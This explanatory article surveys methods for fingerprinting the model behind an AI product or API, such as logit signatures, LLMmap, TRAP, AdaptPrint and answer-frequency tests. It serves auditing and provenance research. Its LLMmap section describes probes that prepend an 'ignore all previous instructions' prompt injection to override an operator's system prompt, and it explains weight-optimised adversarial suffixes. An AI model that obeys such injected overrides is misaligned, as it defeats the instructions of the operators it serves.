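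The size of the hidden vector is a much weaker clue than the subspace, because Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, from two different companies, both use vectors of 7,168 numbers.

Endpoints have since restricted the log-probabilities they return. By 2025 OpenAI's chat interface reported at most 20 for each position, and only for some models, while Anthropic's reported none. A tester can't use 20 values to check a large model's subspace, because some hidden vector of 4,096 numbers will fit almost any 20 values. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, better than chance, details of the input that the query hadn't asked about. A tester with a reference model can also compare its values with the reported ones for the same prompt, or track the reported values over time.

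In 2025 Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta described a stricter signature in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the final multiplication, which places it on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid inside the subspace, and the model's outputs lie on that ellipsoid. Someone who has mapped only the subspace can forge outputs within it, but would find it very hard to place them on the ellipsoid. Honest testers also face this difficulty, since the researchers could recover the ellipsoid from the outputs of small models but judged this infeasible for models of commercial size. They propose that a provider, who already knows the ellipsoid, let a trusted party check outputs against it.

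None of this would have worked well on Composer 2, because Cursor's users see text and code edits, not log-probabilities. Cursor also updated all the model's weights during reinforcement learning, so Composer's W, and therefore its subspace, probably differs slightly from Kimi's. The signature is most useful to a licensor when the derived model's maker has not changed the last layer, as with some further training methods that need little compute.

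### Response times

Models usually send their replies one token at a time, and the gaps between tokens depend on the size of the model, the hardware and the serving software. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues used these gaps to tell models apart in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, published in 2025, even when the traffic was encrypted. But an operator can change the timing without changing the model's behavior. Cursor sold Composer 2 at two speeds and said they were equally capable. It also trained extra layers, which were not part of Kimi, to guess several tokens ahead and speed up answers. A timing test might therefore have separated two versions of Composer while missing its link with Kimi. Timing is more useful for detecting that something has changed, or that an endpoint routes some requests differently.

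### What "built on" means

Robinson confirmed this but said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model, with Cursor's own training accounting for the rest. Outsiders can't check the figure, which VentureBeat and eWeek report as a share of total compute and The Decoder describes as a quarter of the pretraining.

Cursor certainly did more than lightly adjust the model. It first trained the model at length on mostly code, then on longer documents, and then on specific coding tasks. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model attempted realistic tasks in a copy of the editor's environment. Cursor rewarded correct solutions, good coding style and good communication, and penalized taking too long over easy requests. A fingerprint based on style would measure the habits that these rewards and penalties targeted.

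Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, shows why the base model's share of compute is a poor measure of descent. Cursor says the model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, and according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, 85% of its compute went into Cursor's further training. Build Fast with AI divides the other 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. If Cursor counted the same way both times, its own training used three times the base's compute for Composer 2 and nearly six times for Composer 2.5. The base's share fell from 25% to 15% even though the base was the same, and any company could shrink that share further by training for longer.

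Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both began as Kimi K2.5's weights, so in this sense they are derived models, however long Cursor trained them. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5 at 1.04 trillion parameters (weights), with 32 billion active for each token, the same as Kimi K2.5. But Kimi K2.5 accepts images and up to 256,000 tokens of text, while the article lists Composer 2.5 as accepting only text, up to 200,000 tokens. A tester who relied on these limits could have wrongly ruled out Kimi K2.5 as the base.

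The starting weights matter to a customer worried about what Moonshot taught the model. As with the Federal Register's tool, where the data goes depends on who runs the model, and Moonshot said Composer 2 ran on Fireworks' servers. Someone choosing a tool for its quality can mostly ignore the base model and test Composer itself.

### How well lineage tests survive further training

The available evidence suggests that if Fynn had found no name, it might have been hard to show from Composer's replies that it came from Kimi. Shao and colleagues compared lineage tests on 149 models derived from seven base models, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions and products with different system prompts. They allowed each test 200 queries.

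Their own method, ZeroPrint, measures how replies change when the prompt changes slightly. It takes two code-completion prompts and makes four variants of each by swapping words for similar ones. It sends all ten prompts 20 times and converts prompts and replies into vectors that represent their meaning. It then estimates a matrix J that best predicts the change in the reply from the change in the prompt:

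Δreply ≈ J × Δprompt

The tester calls the two models related if the suspect's J is similar enough to the supposed parent's. The idea is that a model's reactions to small changes reveal more about its weights than its replies do.

| Method | What it examines | Derived models caught at a 1% false positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Internal activity (white-box) | 63.4% | 0.896 |
| ZeroPrint | Changes in replies | 36.6% | 0.720 |
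| Model Equality Testing | Distribution of replies | 32.9% | 0.661 |
| Sentence embeddings | Meaning of replies | 28.2% | 0.581 |
| LLMmap | Replies to a few chosen questions | 25.3% | 0.632 |
| TRAP | Planned answers to crafted prompts | 22.7% | 0.712 |

AUC is the chance that a related pair gets a higher score than an unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. ZeroPrint had the best black-box result, 0.720. This rose to 0.778 with 14 variants of each prompt, which takes 600 queries. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the standard version missed nearly two-thirds of the derived models.

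These figures show why a tokenizer match is useful even though it only identifies a family. A tester with no leads might compare a product with 100 possible parents, one of which is correct. At the 1% setting, ZeroPrint would flag about one wrong parent on average and would have a 37% chance of flagging the right one. If a token test first cuts the list to five, including the right parent, the expected number of wrong flags falls to 0.04. The true figure would probably be higher, because models that share a tokenizer are often related, but the improvement would still be large. The chance of missing the right parent stays the same, so a negative result is still weak evidence against a candidate.

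A licensor who holds the parent model's weights can design prompts to identify its descendants. *ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes simple questions such as "Where does the sun rise?" and uses the weights to compute a prefix of word fragments that makes the parent give a chosen wrong answer, such as "north". The prefix avoids fragments that hint at that answer, so unrelated models should still say "east". Models fine-tuned from the parent gave the chosen wrong answers significantly more often than unrelated models did. Jin and colleagues treat a high rate only as a preliminary sign of descent, which seems right, since a model can also give a wrong answer for other reasons.

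It is hard to say how well either approach would work on Composer. Shao and colleagues compared models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, and Jin and colleagues worked with two parent models of about 7 billion, while Kimi has a trillion. ZeroPrint did better with code prompts than with general questions, which Shao and colleagues attribute to code producing more uniform replies. The opposite might be true for Composer, because Cursor's training concentrated on code and changed Kimi most there. Composer's answers to general questions might keep more of Kimi's habits, provided the editor lets the model answer them.

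Cursor's later models may pose the opposite problem. If Cursor reuses Kimi's tokenizer in a model trained from scratch, token counts will still match Kimi's, but this time Du's inference would be wrong. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. In November, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Cursor had told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open models. Cursor had already begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Grok's developer. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product became Grok Build on 30 November but kept the software that runs its agents.

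## LLMmap: a few chosen questions and a trained classifier

Someone using a bank's chat window sees only the text of the replies, with no model names in the traffic, token counts or log-probabilities. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a tool that identifies the model from text alone and usually needs only eight replies. It is named after Nmap, a program that identifies a remote computer's operating system by sending it unusual data and comparing its reactions with a database. LLMmap does much the same with unusual questions.

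### Choosing the questions

A good probe gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from any one model regardless of the system prompt, temperature or retrieved documents. An easy exam question is a poor probe because most models give the same right answer, and so is a request for a poem, because the same model writes a new poem each time.

Pasquini and colleagues wrote some probes by hand, had ChatGPT generate similar ones, and ended up with about 50. They then built the final set one probe at a time. At each step they tried each remaining probe in turn, trained a classifier on the enlarged set, and kept the probe that raised accuracy most. Choosing eight probes from 50 this way takes about 370 training runs. A probe that separates only two models can still be chosen if the probes already in the set confuse those two.

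The table lists the eight probes. Its last column follows the invented bank's chatbot, with invented replies.

| Probe | Why models differ | The bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who created you? * | Developers train in different names, and models pick up wrong ones | Credits OpenAI |
| How do I build a bomb? | Refusals have characteristic wording | Apologizes and refuses in one sentence |
| How large is your training dataset? | Models often invent an answer, each in its own way | Describes "a large set of banking conversations" |
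| True or false: climate change is a pressing issue | Most agree, but at different lengths | "True", then a paragraph |
| What is your data cutoff? | Dates differ, and some are correct | Gives a month in 2023 |
| Which LLM are you exactly? * | As with the first probe | Says GPT-4 |
| A greeting in French, English and Spanish | Models reply in different languages | Replies in English |
| Is 9/11 real? * | Developers train models to handle such topics carefully | A long, sober yes |

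The asterisks mark probes that begin with a string of brackets and an order to ignore all previous instructions. This is a *prompt injection*, text meant to override the operator's system prompt. In one test, adding it to the question about the model's creator raised accuracy by 4%. It did little for the bomb question, because models tend to refuse that question regardless of the system prompt.

Two of LLMmap's probes ask the model for its name, and the answer can help identify the model even when it is false. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrongly answered that it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered "Phi". The wrong answer helps tell the two apart, as long as the tester has recorded which models give it.

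### Turning replies into a fingerprint

LLMmap passes each probe and each reply through an existing *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of 1,024 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It joins each probe's list to its reply's list and compresses the result to 384 numbers. A small neural network then combines the eight compressed lists into one list of 384 numbers, the fingerprint. The network has about 8 million parameters, so it runs on an ordinary computer.

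To train the network, the researchers simulated 75 applications for each of 42 models. They varied the temperature between 0 and 1 and drew from a collection of 60 system prompts, including instructions for a banking assistant and a library guide. About a fifth of the applications also used either retrieval, with four to six passages inserted before the question, or chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason in steps. Sending eight probes to each application gave 42 × 75 × 8 = 25,200 replies. They tested the network with system prompts and templates that were not in the training data, so that it could not score well by recognizing the prompts instead of the models.

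The closed-set version ends in a layer that produces one score for each of the 42 models, and the highest score wins. The open-set version trains on pairs of fingerprints. The training pulls two fingerprints together if they come from the same model in different set-ups, and pushes them apart if they come from different models. The tester then stores an average fingerprint for each known model and compares a new fingerprint u with each stored one v:

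distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Suppose the bank's chatbot runs on Phi-3-mini-128k, and its eight replies give these invented distances:

| Library entry | Distance |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 0.14 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 0.22 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 0.39 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.83 |

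The classifier's top match is Phi-3-mini-128k, although the chatbot answered "GPT-4". The runner-up is the same model with a shorter context window, so the tester can be surer of "Phi-3-mini" than of the exact version. Pasquini and colleagues ran a real demonstration on this model through the web page of HuggingChat, an open-source chat program, with a randomly chosen system prompt, and the correct version ranked first.

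### The original results and later tests

In 2024 the closed-set version identified the right model out of 42, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 90% accuracy after three probes. Accuracy levelled off at 95.3% after eight. LLMmap identified every model at least 90% of the time except Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it identified 84% of the time. When it was wrong about that model, it mostly confused it with close relatives such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B, another company's fine-tuned version of it.

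The open-set version reached 91% accuracy. The researchers also left each model out of the network's training in turn and added only that model's fingerprint to the library, as a user would with a new release. Accuracy fell to 81%.

Later researchers have got much lower figures.

| Test | Candidates | LLMmap's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, closed set | 42 | 95.3% |
| Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025 | 14 | 74.4% |
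| Li and colleagues, 2026, library recorded under one system prompt | 27 | 36.6% |
| Li and colleagues, 2026, library recorded under many system prompts | 12 | 57.4% |

Bhardwaj and Mishra retrained LLMmap, mostly on models from 2024. They had to write their own system prompts because the original paper included only examples. They also trained at temperatures below 0.5 and tested at temperatures above it, which made their test harder than the original. Accuracy rose only from 71.8% with one probe to 74.4% with ten.

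Li and colleagues tested LLMmap as a rival to their own method, using newer models including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They matched replies against stored fingerprints, so the fairest comparison is with the original 81%, not the 95%. The 36.6% is also somewhat unfair to LLMmap, which normally averages fingerprints over many set-ups. When the library included many system prompts but fewer candidate models, LLMmap's accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. The shorter list must account for some of that rise, but the same change improved Li and colleagues' own method by only about 6 points.

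Even 57.4% is poor with 12 candidates. One likely reason is the length of the system prompts. Ten of the 18 came from real services and were on average more than eight times as long as the six taken from LLMmap's collection, and longer system prompts influence the reply more.

Ordinary safety filters are another obstacle. Li and colleagues found that one filter flagged three of LLMmap's eight probes as prompt injections, and another flagged four as jailbreak attempts. They also paired each probe with 18 kinds of assistant, and a third filter flagged 133 of the 144 pairs as off-topic. A bank's chatbot with such a filter would answer almost every probe with the same stock refusal, whatever model it used.

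### Letting models write the questions

In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) identified 25 recent models with 99.0% accuracy from ten multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the low scores are not due to newer models being too alike. The questions ask for preferences, and language models help to write them and choose the options. When the researchers asked four models to pick a token for a board game, all four chose "meeple" 20 times out of 20, so the question could not tell them apart. After the researchers removed that option, GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always chose the knight, Claude Sonnet 5 the thimble, Gemini 3.7 Flash the cone and Kimi K2.6 the car.

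CAPTA is meant for website operators who want to know which model controls a visiting AI agent. The website presents the questions as a CAPTCHA, a test that normally checks whether a visitor is human. Agents answer so that they can continue their task. A chatbot for bank customers might decline to choose a board-game token, so the 99% may not apply to it.

*Hide and Seek* (Iourovitski, Sharma and Talwar, 2024), an earlier attempt to write questions automatically, did less well. It had one language model, the "auditor", write prompts for a small group of models, two of which were identical or from the same family. A second language model, the "detective", read the replies and guessed which two were related. The auditor then saw the result and tried to write a better prompt. After a few practice rounds, the detective found the right pair 72% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing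 among five models.

The most useful prompts set many conditions at once, such as a request for a 20-line Shakespearean poem with six metaphors and three required words. But the method failed in all five trials with Phi-2, a small model that could not follow such instructions well. Each trial had at most ten rounds, and each family had only a few trials, so the 72% is a rough figure. It also measures only whether the detective can match two models it is given. To name an unknown model this way, a tester would have to include another model from the same family in the comparison.

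### TRAP: a prompt made for one model

LLMmap identifies which model a product uses, but a developer who suspects that the model is theirs only needs to test for that one. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) does this with a prompt that makes one particular model give an answer chosen in advance.

The developer starts with a request for a random four-digit number and secretly picks a target, say 5208. A program adds a string of tokens to the request and changes them over 1,500 steps to make the developer's model more likely to answer 5208. The program needs access to the model's weights to work out which changes will help. The finished string looks like gibberish, but the developer's model should answer 5208 when given it, while any other model should give some other number.

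The program can hide the answer in the string, which lets other models give it too. When the researchers banned only digits, one string contained "forty", "seven" and "XIII", and an unrelated model consistently answered 4713. So they also banned 445 words connected with numbers. For Llama-2-7B-chat, this reduced the rate at which other models gave the target answer from 1.35% to 0.13%.

The main results for the same model show a trade-off in the length of the number:

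| Digits in the target | Llama-2-7B-chat gives it | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 0.001% |

The 0.001% is the chance of guessing five random digits. The researchers used it as a minimum because no other model gave the target in the test. A four-digit match is still strong evidence from a single reply. TRAP also separated models of different sizes from the same family. When a prompt worked on Llama-2-7B-chat, the 13-billion-parameter version never gave the target.

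A missing match is weaker evidence than a match, because some system prompts stopped the right model from giving the target answer, and temperatures above 1 made matches less frequent. A bank's customer could not make this kind of test prompt for Claude or GPT, since only their developers have the weights.

### AdaptPrint: probes built from the target's own replies

LLMmap's probes are fixed, and TRAP's depend on the model the tester suspects. AdaptPrint, Li and colleagues' method, builds its probes from what the product has just answered. The idea is that a long reply already reflects the hidden system prompt, so giving that reply to a candidate model provides much of the same context without the tester seeing the prompt.

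For the bank's chatbot, an auxiliary model might write a question about which of two accounts suits a customer who travels often. It aims for a question that leads to one stable line of reasoning but leaves some freedom in the wording. The tester puts the question to the chatbot and to each candidate, then makes three comparisons:

- Direct probing compares the candidates' answers with the chatbot's.
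- Continuation probing cuts the chatbot's answer partway through, has each candidate finish it, and compares the endings. The method tries three cutting points and keeps the best two scores.
- Follow-up probing asks another question, gives the candidates the chatbot's earlier answer as context, and compares the new replies.

Each comparison gives equal weight to similarity of meaning and to the number of short word sequences the two texts share. The method picks the candidate with the highest total.

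AdaptPrint was 80.6% accurate in tests with three starting questions, 12 target models and 18 system prompts. With only one starting question, accuracy was between 56% and 66%. No single comparison was more than 68% accurate, so the comparisons evidently capture different information. Only 3 of 54 starting questions counted as off-topic, because the method writes them to suit the product.

AdaptPrint's main weakness in these tests was its sensitivity to reply length. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 often wrote much longer answers than the other models, which lowered its score even when it covered the same content. With a different measure of overlap, AdaptPrint identified MiMo-V2.5 in 13 of 18 cases, but overall accuracy fell to 32.4% when that measure was used for every model. AdaptPrint also assumes that the same model answers both the first question and the follow-up, but a product that routes requests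 may use a different model for each.

### Reading ordinary traffic

LLMmap can also identify models from everyday requests, but it needs more of them. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on 30 such requests, including rewriting a sentence and finding a synonym, and it reached about 90% accuracy. It had needed only three of their special probes to reach that level. If everyday replies identify a model, a tester may not need to send any probes. A company could instead read the logs of AI tools that its staff already use.

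Bhardwaj and Mishra tested this kind of passive reading and combined it with LLMmap. They collected 14 models' replies to 5,000 ordinary prompts and trained ModernBERT, a small text-reading model, to recognize the writer. They then took a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities:

P(model) = α × P(LLMmap) + (1 − α) × P(passive)

Suppose LLMmap gives model A a probability of 50% and B 40%, while the passive classifier gives A 20% and B 70%. Averaging them with α = 0.5 gives A 35% and B 55%, so adding the passive classifier changes the top match from A to B.

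| Method | One reply | Ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Passive reading | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| LLMmap | 71.8% | 74.4% |
| Both | 80.5% | 86.5% |

The combination works because the two methods make different mistakes. On DeepSeek, LLMmap was right 75% of the time and the passive classifier 99%, but on Mixtral LLMmap did slightly better than the classifier. A third method, in which a language model repeatedly pressed each application for its model's name, was right only 31.6% of the time and added almost nothing to the other two.

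Each test application used a single model. Real logs may mix replies from several models, and averaging over them could produce a confident identification that is wrong for many requests.

### When the model is not in the library

LLMmap's closed-set version can only return one of its 42 model names. The open-set version has a similar problem, because some library entry is always the nearest. Suppose a second chatbot runs on a model released last week, and its three smallest distances are 0.44 to OpenChat 3.5, 0.47 to Phi-3-mini-128k and 0.49 to Phi-3-mini-4k. Without a way to reject a match, LLMmap would report OpenChat 3.5.

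The tester could reject any match with a distance above a set threshold, but Pasquini and colleagues found that the smallest distance varied too much from model to model for a single threshold to be reliable. A threshold of 0.30 would work for these two chatbots, because the second would become "unknown" and the bank's chatbot, at 0.14, would keep its match.

Changing a model's settings can also alter its fingerprint as much as changing the model does. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 41 models with its own type of fingerprint, scoring the distance between fingerprints from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's fingerprint by 0.975 on average, while the average distance between two models of the same family was 0.943. A tester who sets a strict threshold for a match may therefore reject the right model because the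 operator changed the temperature, and loosening the threshold may let in another model from the same family.

Pasquini and colleagues instead trained a second classifier that uses the whole set of distances, including their average and spread. On ten models new to the system, it was right 82.3% of the time about whether the model was in the library. Models missing from the library made up half of the test cases, which is probably a far larger share than a tester would usually meet. If the error rate were the same for known and missing models, and only 5% of products ran on a missing one, about four in five "unknown" verdicts would be wrong.

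AdaptPrint decides whether to accept a match by the gap between the best and second-best matches. In the example, the gap is 0.08 for the bank's chatbot and 0.03 for the second one, so a required gap of 0.05 would separate them. This avoids the problem that typical distances differ between models, but it works poorly when the library contains nearly identical models. A product that runs on Llama-3-70B may match Smaug-Llama-3-70B almost as closely, so the tester would reject a match that was correct or nearly so. In that case, it would make more sense to report only the family.

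*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study of coding agents, combines the two approaches. Its detector considers both how well the best match fits and how far it stands out from the others. The researchers tuned the detector on one group of missing models and tested it on another. Otherwise it could have learned to recognize those particular models, and its test score would have been a poor guide to how well it handles new ones.

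If the product runs on a derived model, the nearest match may still help identify the parent model. Li and colleagues tested two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B at six settings each, and AdaptPrint ranked the parent first in 8 of the 12 tests. LLMmap did worse in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), where it ranked the correct parent first for 5 of 22 derived models and in the top three for 11.

How closely a derived model resembles the original depends on what the extra training changed. Pasquini and colleagues compared five derived versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the original. The closest was a version whose makers had removed its refusals, since it answered most other questions as before. The farthest was a medical version whose training had changed two of the things LLMmap relies on most. It claimed to come from OpenAI and phrased its refusals differently.

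### The cost of keeping a library current

To add a model to LLMmap's closed-set version, a tester following the original recipe collects about 600 new replies and then retrains the classifier. Richardeau and colleagues estimated that retraining LLMmap for their experiments would cost roughly 20 times as much as retraining their own simpler classifier. The open-set version needs only a new library entry, but it was 81% accurate on models added this way, compared with 91% on models used in training.

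Hu and colleagues found a similar difference in a library of 115 models. They recorded 640 replies from each model, at varied temperatures, and 80 from each endpoint under test. Choosing the nearest stored fingerprint was right 81.3% of the time. A classifier trained on all the models together was right 89.9% of the time, but it has to be retrained for every new model. Most of that work is recording the new model's behavior, and the retraining can be quick. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which identifies AI agents from how they use a web page, reports that retraining its classifier takes seconds once the recordings exist.

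AdaptPrint needs no stored fingerprints, because it queries the candidates again for each product. With 27 candidates and three starting questions, that takes 405 queries to the candidates and six to the product, and costs about $0.04 in total. The tester still has to keep the list of candidates up to date and have working access to every model on it, so the list can't include a model that its developer has withdrawn. A stored fingerprint can still be used after the model is withdrawn, but it can become outdated if the developer changes the model and keeps the name.

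Pasquini and colleagues expected a missing model to be a problem only briefly after its release, until users had added it to a shared library. That is reasonable for models that anyone can query under their own names. But a library could at best have shown that a codenamed release such as Quasar Alpha resembled OpenAI's earlier models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied LLMmap to shadow APIs, where a reseller may also be serving a model the tester has never recorded.

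## One-word answers: identifying a model by how often it gives each reply

LLMmap identifies a model from the content of eight full replies. A cheaper method is to ask for a one-word answer in many separate conversations and count the replies. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, 30 times each. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often and Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often, while GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57.

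A single reply of 42 could come from either Qwen3-Max or GPT-4o. But if GPT-4o gives 42 half the time (an invented figure), a set of ten replies would all be 42 only about once in 1,000 sets.

### Why models have favourite answers

A model's "random" number comes from its next-token probabilities, like any other text. The result is random only if the model gives every number about the same probability.

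Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated these probabilities directly for open models instead of estimating them from samples. Ansari also compared models before and after *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all 15 comparisons, the probabilities were less even after tuning. When choosing a number from 1 to 30, Gemma-3-4B gave 17 a probability slightly below 1 in 30 before tuning and above 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B favored 17 before tuning but chose 15 more than 99% of the time afterwards.

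Tuned models share some habits, such as avoiding round numbers and the two ends of the range. But they differ in which number they give most often, and the untuned model doesn't predict which number that will be.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one item from each of 96 categories, eight times per category. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers, so asking for a tree does little to identify the model. Unusual answers help identify a model when it gives them repeatedly. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as its cheese all eight times.

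Small changes to the question can change a model's favourite answer. Ansari's figures for Qwen3-1.7B come from a test in which the reply already began with "Answer:". Without that opening, the model's favourite was 12. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to pick at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models picked "up" most often. When the same words were listed in a different order, they picked "left" and "right" most often. A tester therefore has to send exactly the same question to every model.

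### Bruckner's test, step by step

Bruckner used ten tasks: a random number up to 10, another up to 100, a favourite number, a random letter, word, colour, animal and city, a favourite colour, and a coin flip. Bruckner posed each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 probes. Using several languages adds information because a model's preferred numbers can change with the language of the question, as Coronado-Blázquez (2025) had found in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*.

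Bruckner sent each probe 30 times at temperature 1, or 15 times to the most expensive models. He used a fixed system prompt requiring a one-word answer, turned reasoning off, and limited replies to 16 tokens. Despite the paper's title, valid answers took one to six tokens. Some providers reject a limit below 16.

The next step was to tidy the answers so that "Blue." and "blue" counted as the same reply, and to leave out refusals and replies of several words. Dividing each answer's count by the total gives its frequency. Bruckner then compared two models' frequencies, p and q, with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

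D = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

D is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two models never give the same answer. The final score is the average of D over all probes with at least ten valid answers from each model. The tester accepts that an endpoint serves the claimed model if the score is below a threshold.

To see how well any threshold would work, Bruckner split each model's replies into two halves, then compared halves from the same model to simulate an honest endpoint and halves from different models to simulate a substitution. A stricter threshold catches more substitutes but also flags more honest endpoints.

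### From 10 queries to 100

Suppose models A and B choose numbers from 1 to 10 with these invented frequencies, and never choose the other six numbers:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 45% | 25% |
| 8 | 10% | 10% |

The averages for 3 and 7 are both 35%, and the answers 4 and 8 contribute nothing because their frequencies match. The distance is therefore

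D = 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.35) + 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.35) ≈ 0.042

This is a small distance. For a single probe, Bruckner's median distance was 0.489 between different models and 0.075 between two halves of the same model's replies. The halves differ only by chance, since each contains at most 15 replies. With so few replies, chance could easily hide the difference between A and B.

Suppose a tester knows these frequencies and has to decide which of the two models an endpoint runs. Only the replies 3 and 7 help distinguish the models, so the best rule is to choose A if 7 comes up more often than 3, choose B if 7 comes up less often, and toss a coin if they tie. Choosing the model with the smaller Jensen–Shannon distance from the observed frequencies gives the same answer.

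| Queries | Chance of choosing the wrong model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 30 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.75% |

With enough queries, the error falls roughly exponentially as their number grows. Zhang and colleagues show the same for IRIS, which uses similar random-choice probes to measure mixtures of models. But more queries help only if the two models give replies at different frequencies. If both always answered 7, repeating the question would not help, and the tester would need a different one.

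### Error rates, cost and stability

Bruckner tested 165 models from 53 providers through OpenRouter. At the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, the false positive and false negative rates were both 7.3%. If one endpoint in ten served a substitute, about four in ten flags would still be wrong at that setting. Using fewer probes saves money but increases the errors:

| Probes | Queries, at 15 per probe | Each error rate |
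|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The whole study took 326,047 replies and cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model. A check with 240 queries costs a few cents at most.

These error rates are probably lower than a real audit's would be, because both halves of a model's replies came from the same period and the same mix of providers. An auditor would usually compare a reseller with a reference from a different source. Bruckner could make this comparison for 34 pairs of providers that served the same model. Their median distance was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between halves of one model's replies and 0.463 between different models. With these pairs, the chance that an honest pair had a smaller distance than a substituted one fell from 97% to 88%.

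Ten of the 34 pairs were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner treats these ten as anomalies worth investigating, but they don't prove substitution, because quantization or updated weights could also explain the differences. Even GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure service and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart.

The study didn't cover changes over several months, but Parikh has some evidence from a follow-up in which 14 models answered the same questions again after intervals of up to three months. Their most common answers matched the earlier ones on 89% of questions. Between two halves of a single day's answers, the most common answers matched on 84%, though those samples were smaller. This suggests little drift, but comparing only the most common answers would miss changes in the rarer ones.

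The frequencies are less informative about a model's family. When Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, 59.5% of the assignments were right, compared with 18.4% by chance. One Nvidia model derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, presumably because Nvidia's further training had replaced Llama's answer patterns.

The most interesting match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and the open model Qwen3-235B. The distance between them was 0.141, about the same as between two halves of one model's replies. Parikh's follow-up used different questions and also found that each was the other's nearest neighbour. Writer has not named a base model. The match makes Qwen a strong candidate, but similar answers can't prove that one model descends from the other.

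### Naming one model out of 94

The follow-up, Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, shows that a tester needs many recorded answers from the known models but only a few from the suspect. Parikh recorded eight answers per question from each of 94 models, to questions such as "Name a cheese" and "Name a poet". The method then works out how likely each model would be to give the suspect's answers. For a model that gave answer a on n of its N recorded tries at a question, the estimated probability is

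P(a) = (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

V is the number of different answers to that question, plus one. The added 0.1 keeps a single new answer from ruling a model out. Suppose one model said "gouda" all eight times and another never did. One "gouda" from the suspect then makes the first model 8.1 / 0.1 = 81 times as likely as the second. Each model's total score is the sum of the logarithms of its probabilities over all questions.

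With one answer to each of 40 questions, the right model scored highest 92.5% of the time. This fell to 54.5% with ten answers and rose to 98.4% with 96. In a direct comparison using 40 answers, this scoring method identified the right model 92% of the time. Jensen–Shannon distance did so only 65% of the time, because one answer per question is far too few to estimate how often the suspect gives each reply. Matching each model's most common answers was right 76% of the time, because it ignores the less common answers that often distinguish similar models.

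Parikh then tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter for $7.20. The method identified the advertised model for 92 of them. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers like those of Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The endpoint also identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and its token counts matched Gemma's exactly. These three independent kinds of evidence make substitution very likely. The provider replied that it served Meta's official version of Maverick but did not explain the token counts. By 20 October 2026 the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter.

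Two other mismatches remain unexplained. Parikh tested only closed-set identification.

### FLIPS: longer random sequences

Bruckner and Parikh wanted to recognize a model despite differences in how providers run it. Richardeau and colleagues wanted FLIPS to detect those differences as well.

FLIPS prompts a model for 500 symbols drawn at random from two choices, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the reply into 0s and 1s. Suppose the first ten are 0101101010. Half are 1s, as a fair coin would give on average, but the symbol changes eight out of nine times, whereas a fair coin would switch about half the time. FLIPS measures 57 such properties. More than half come from a set of tests that NIST, the US standards institute, publishes for checking random-number generators. Others record how each symbol depends on the previous ones, how the sequence starts and how long it is.

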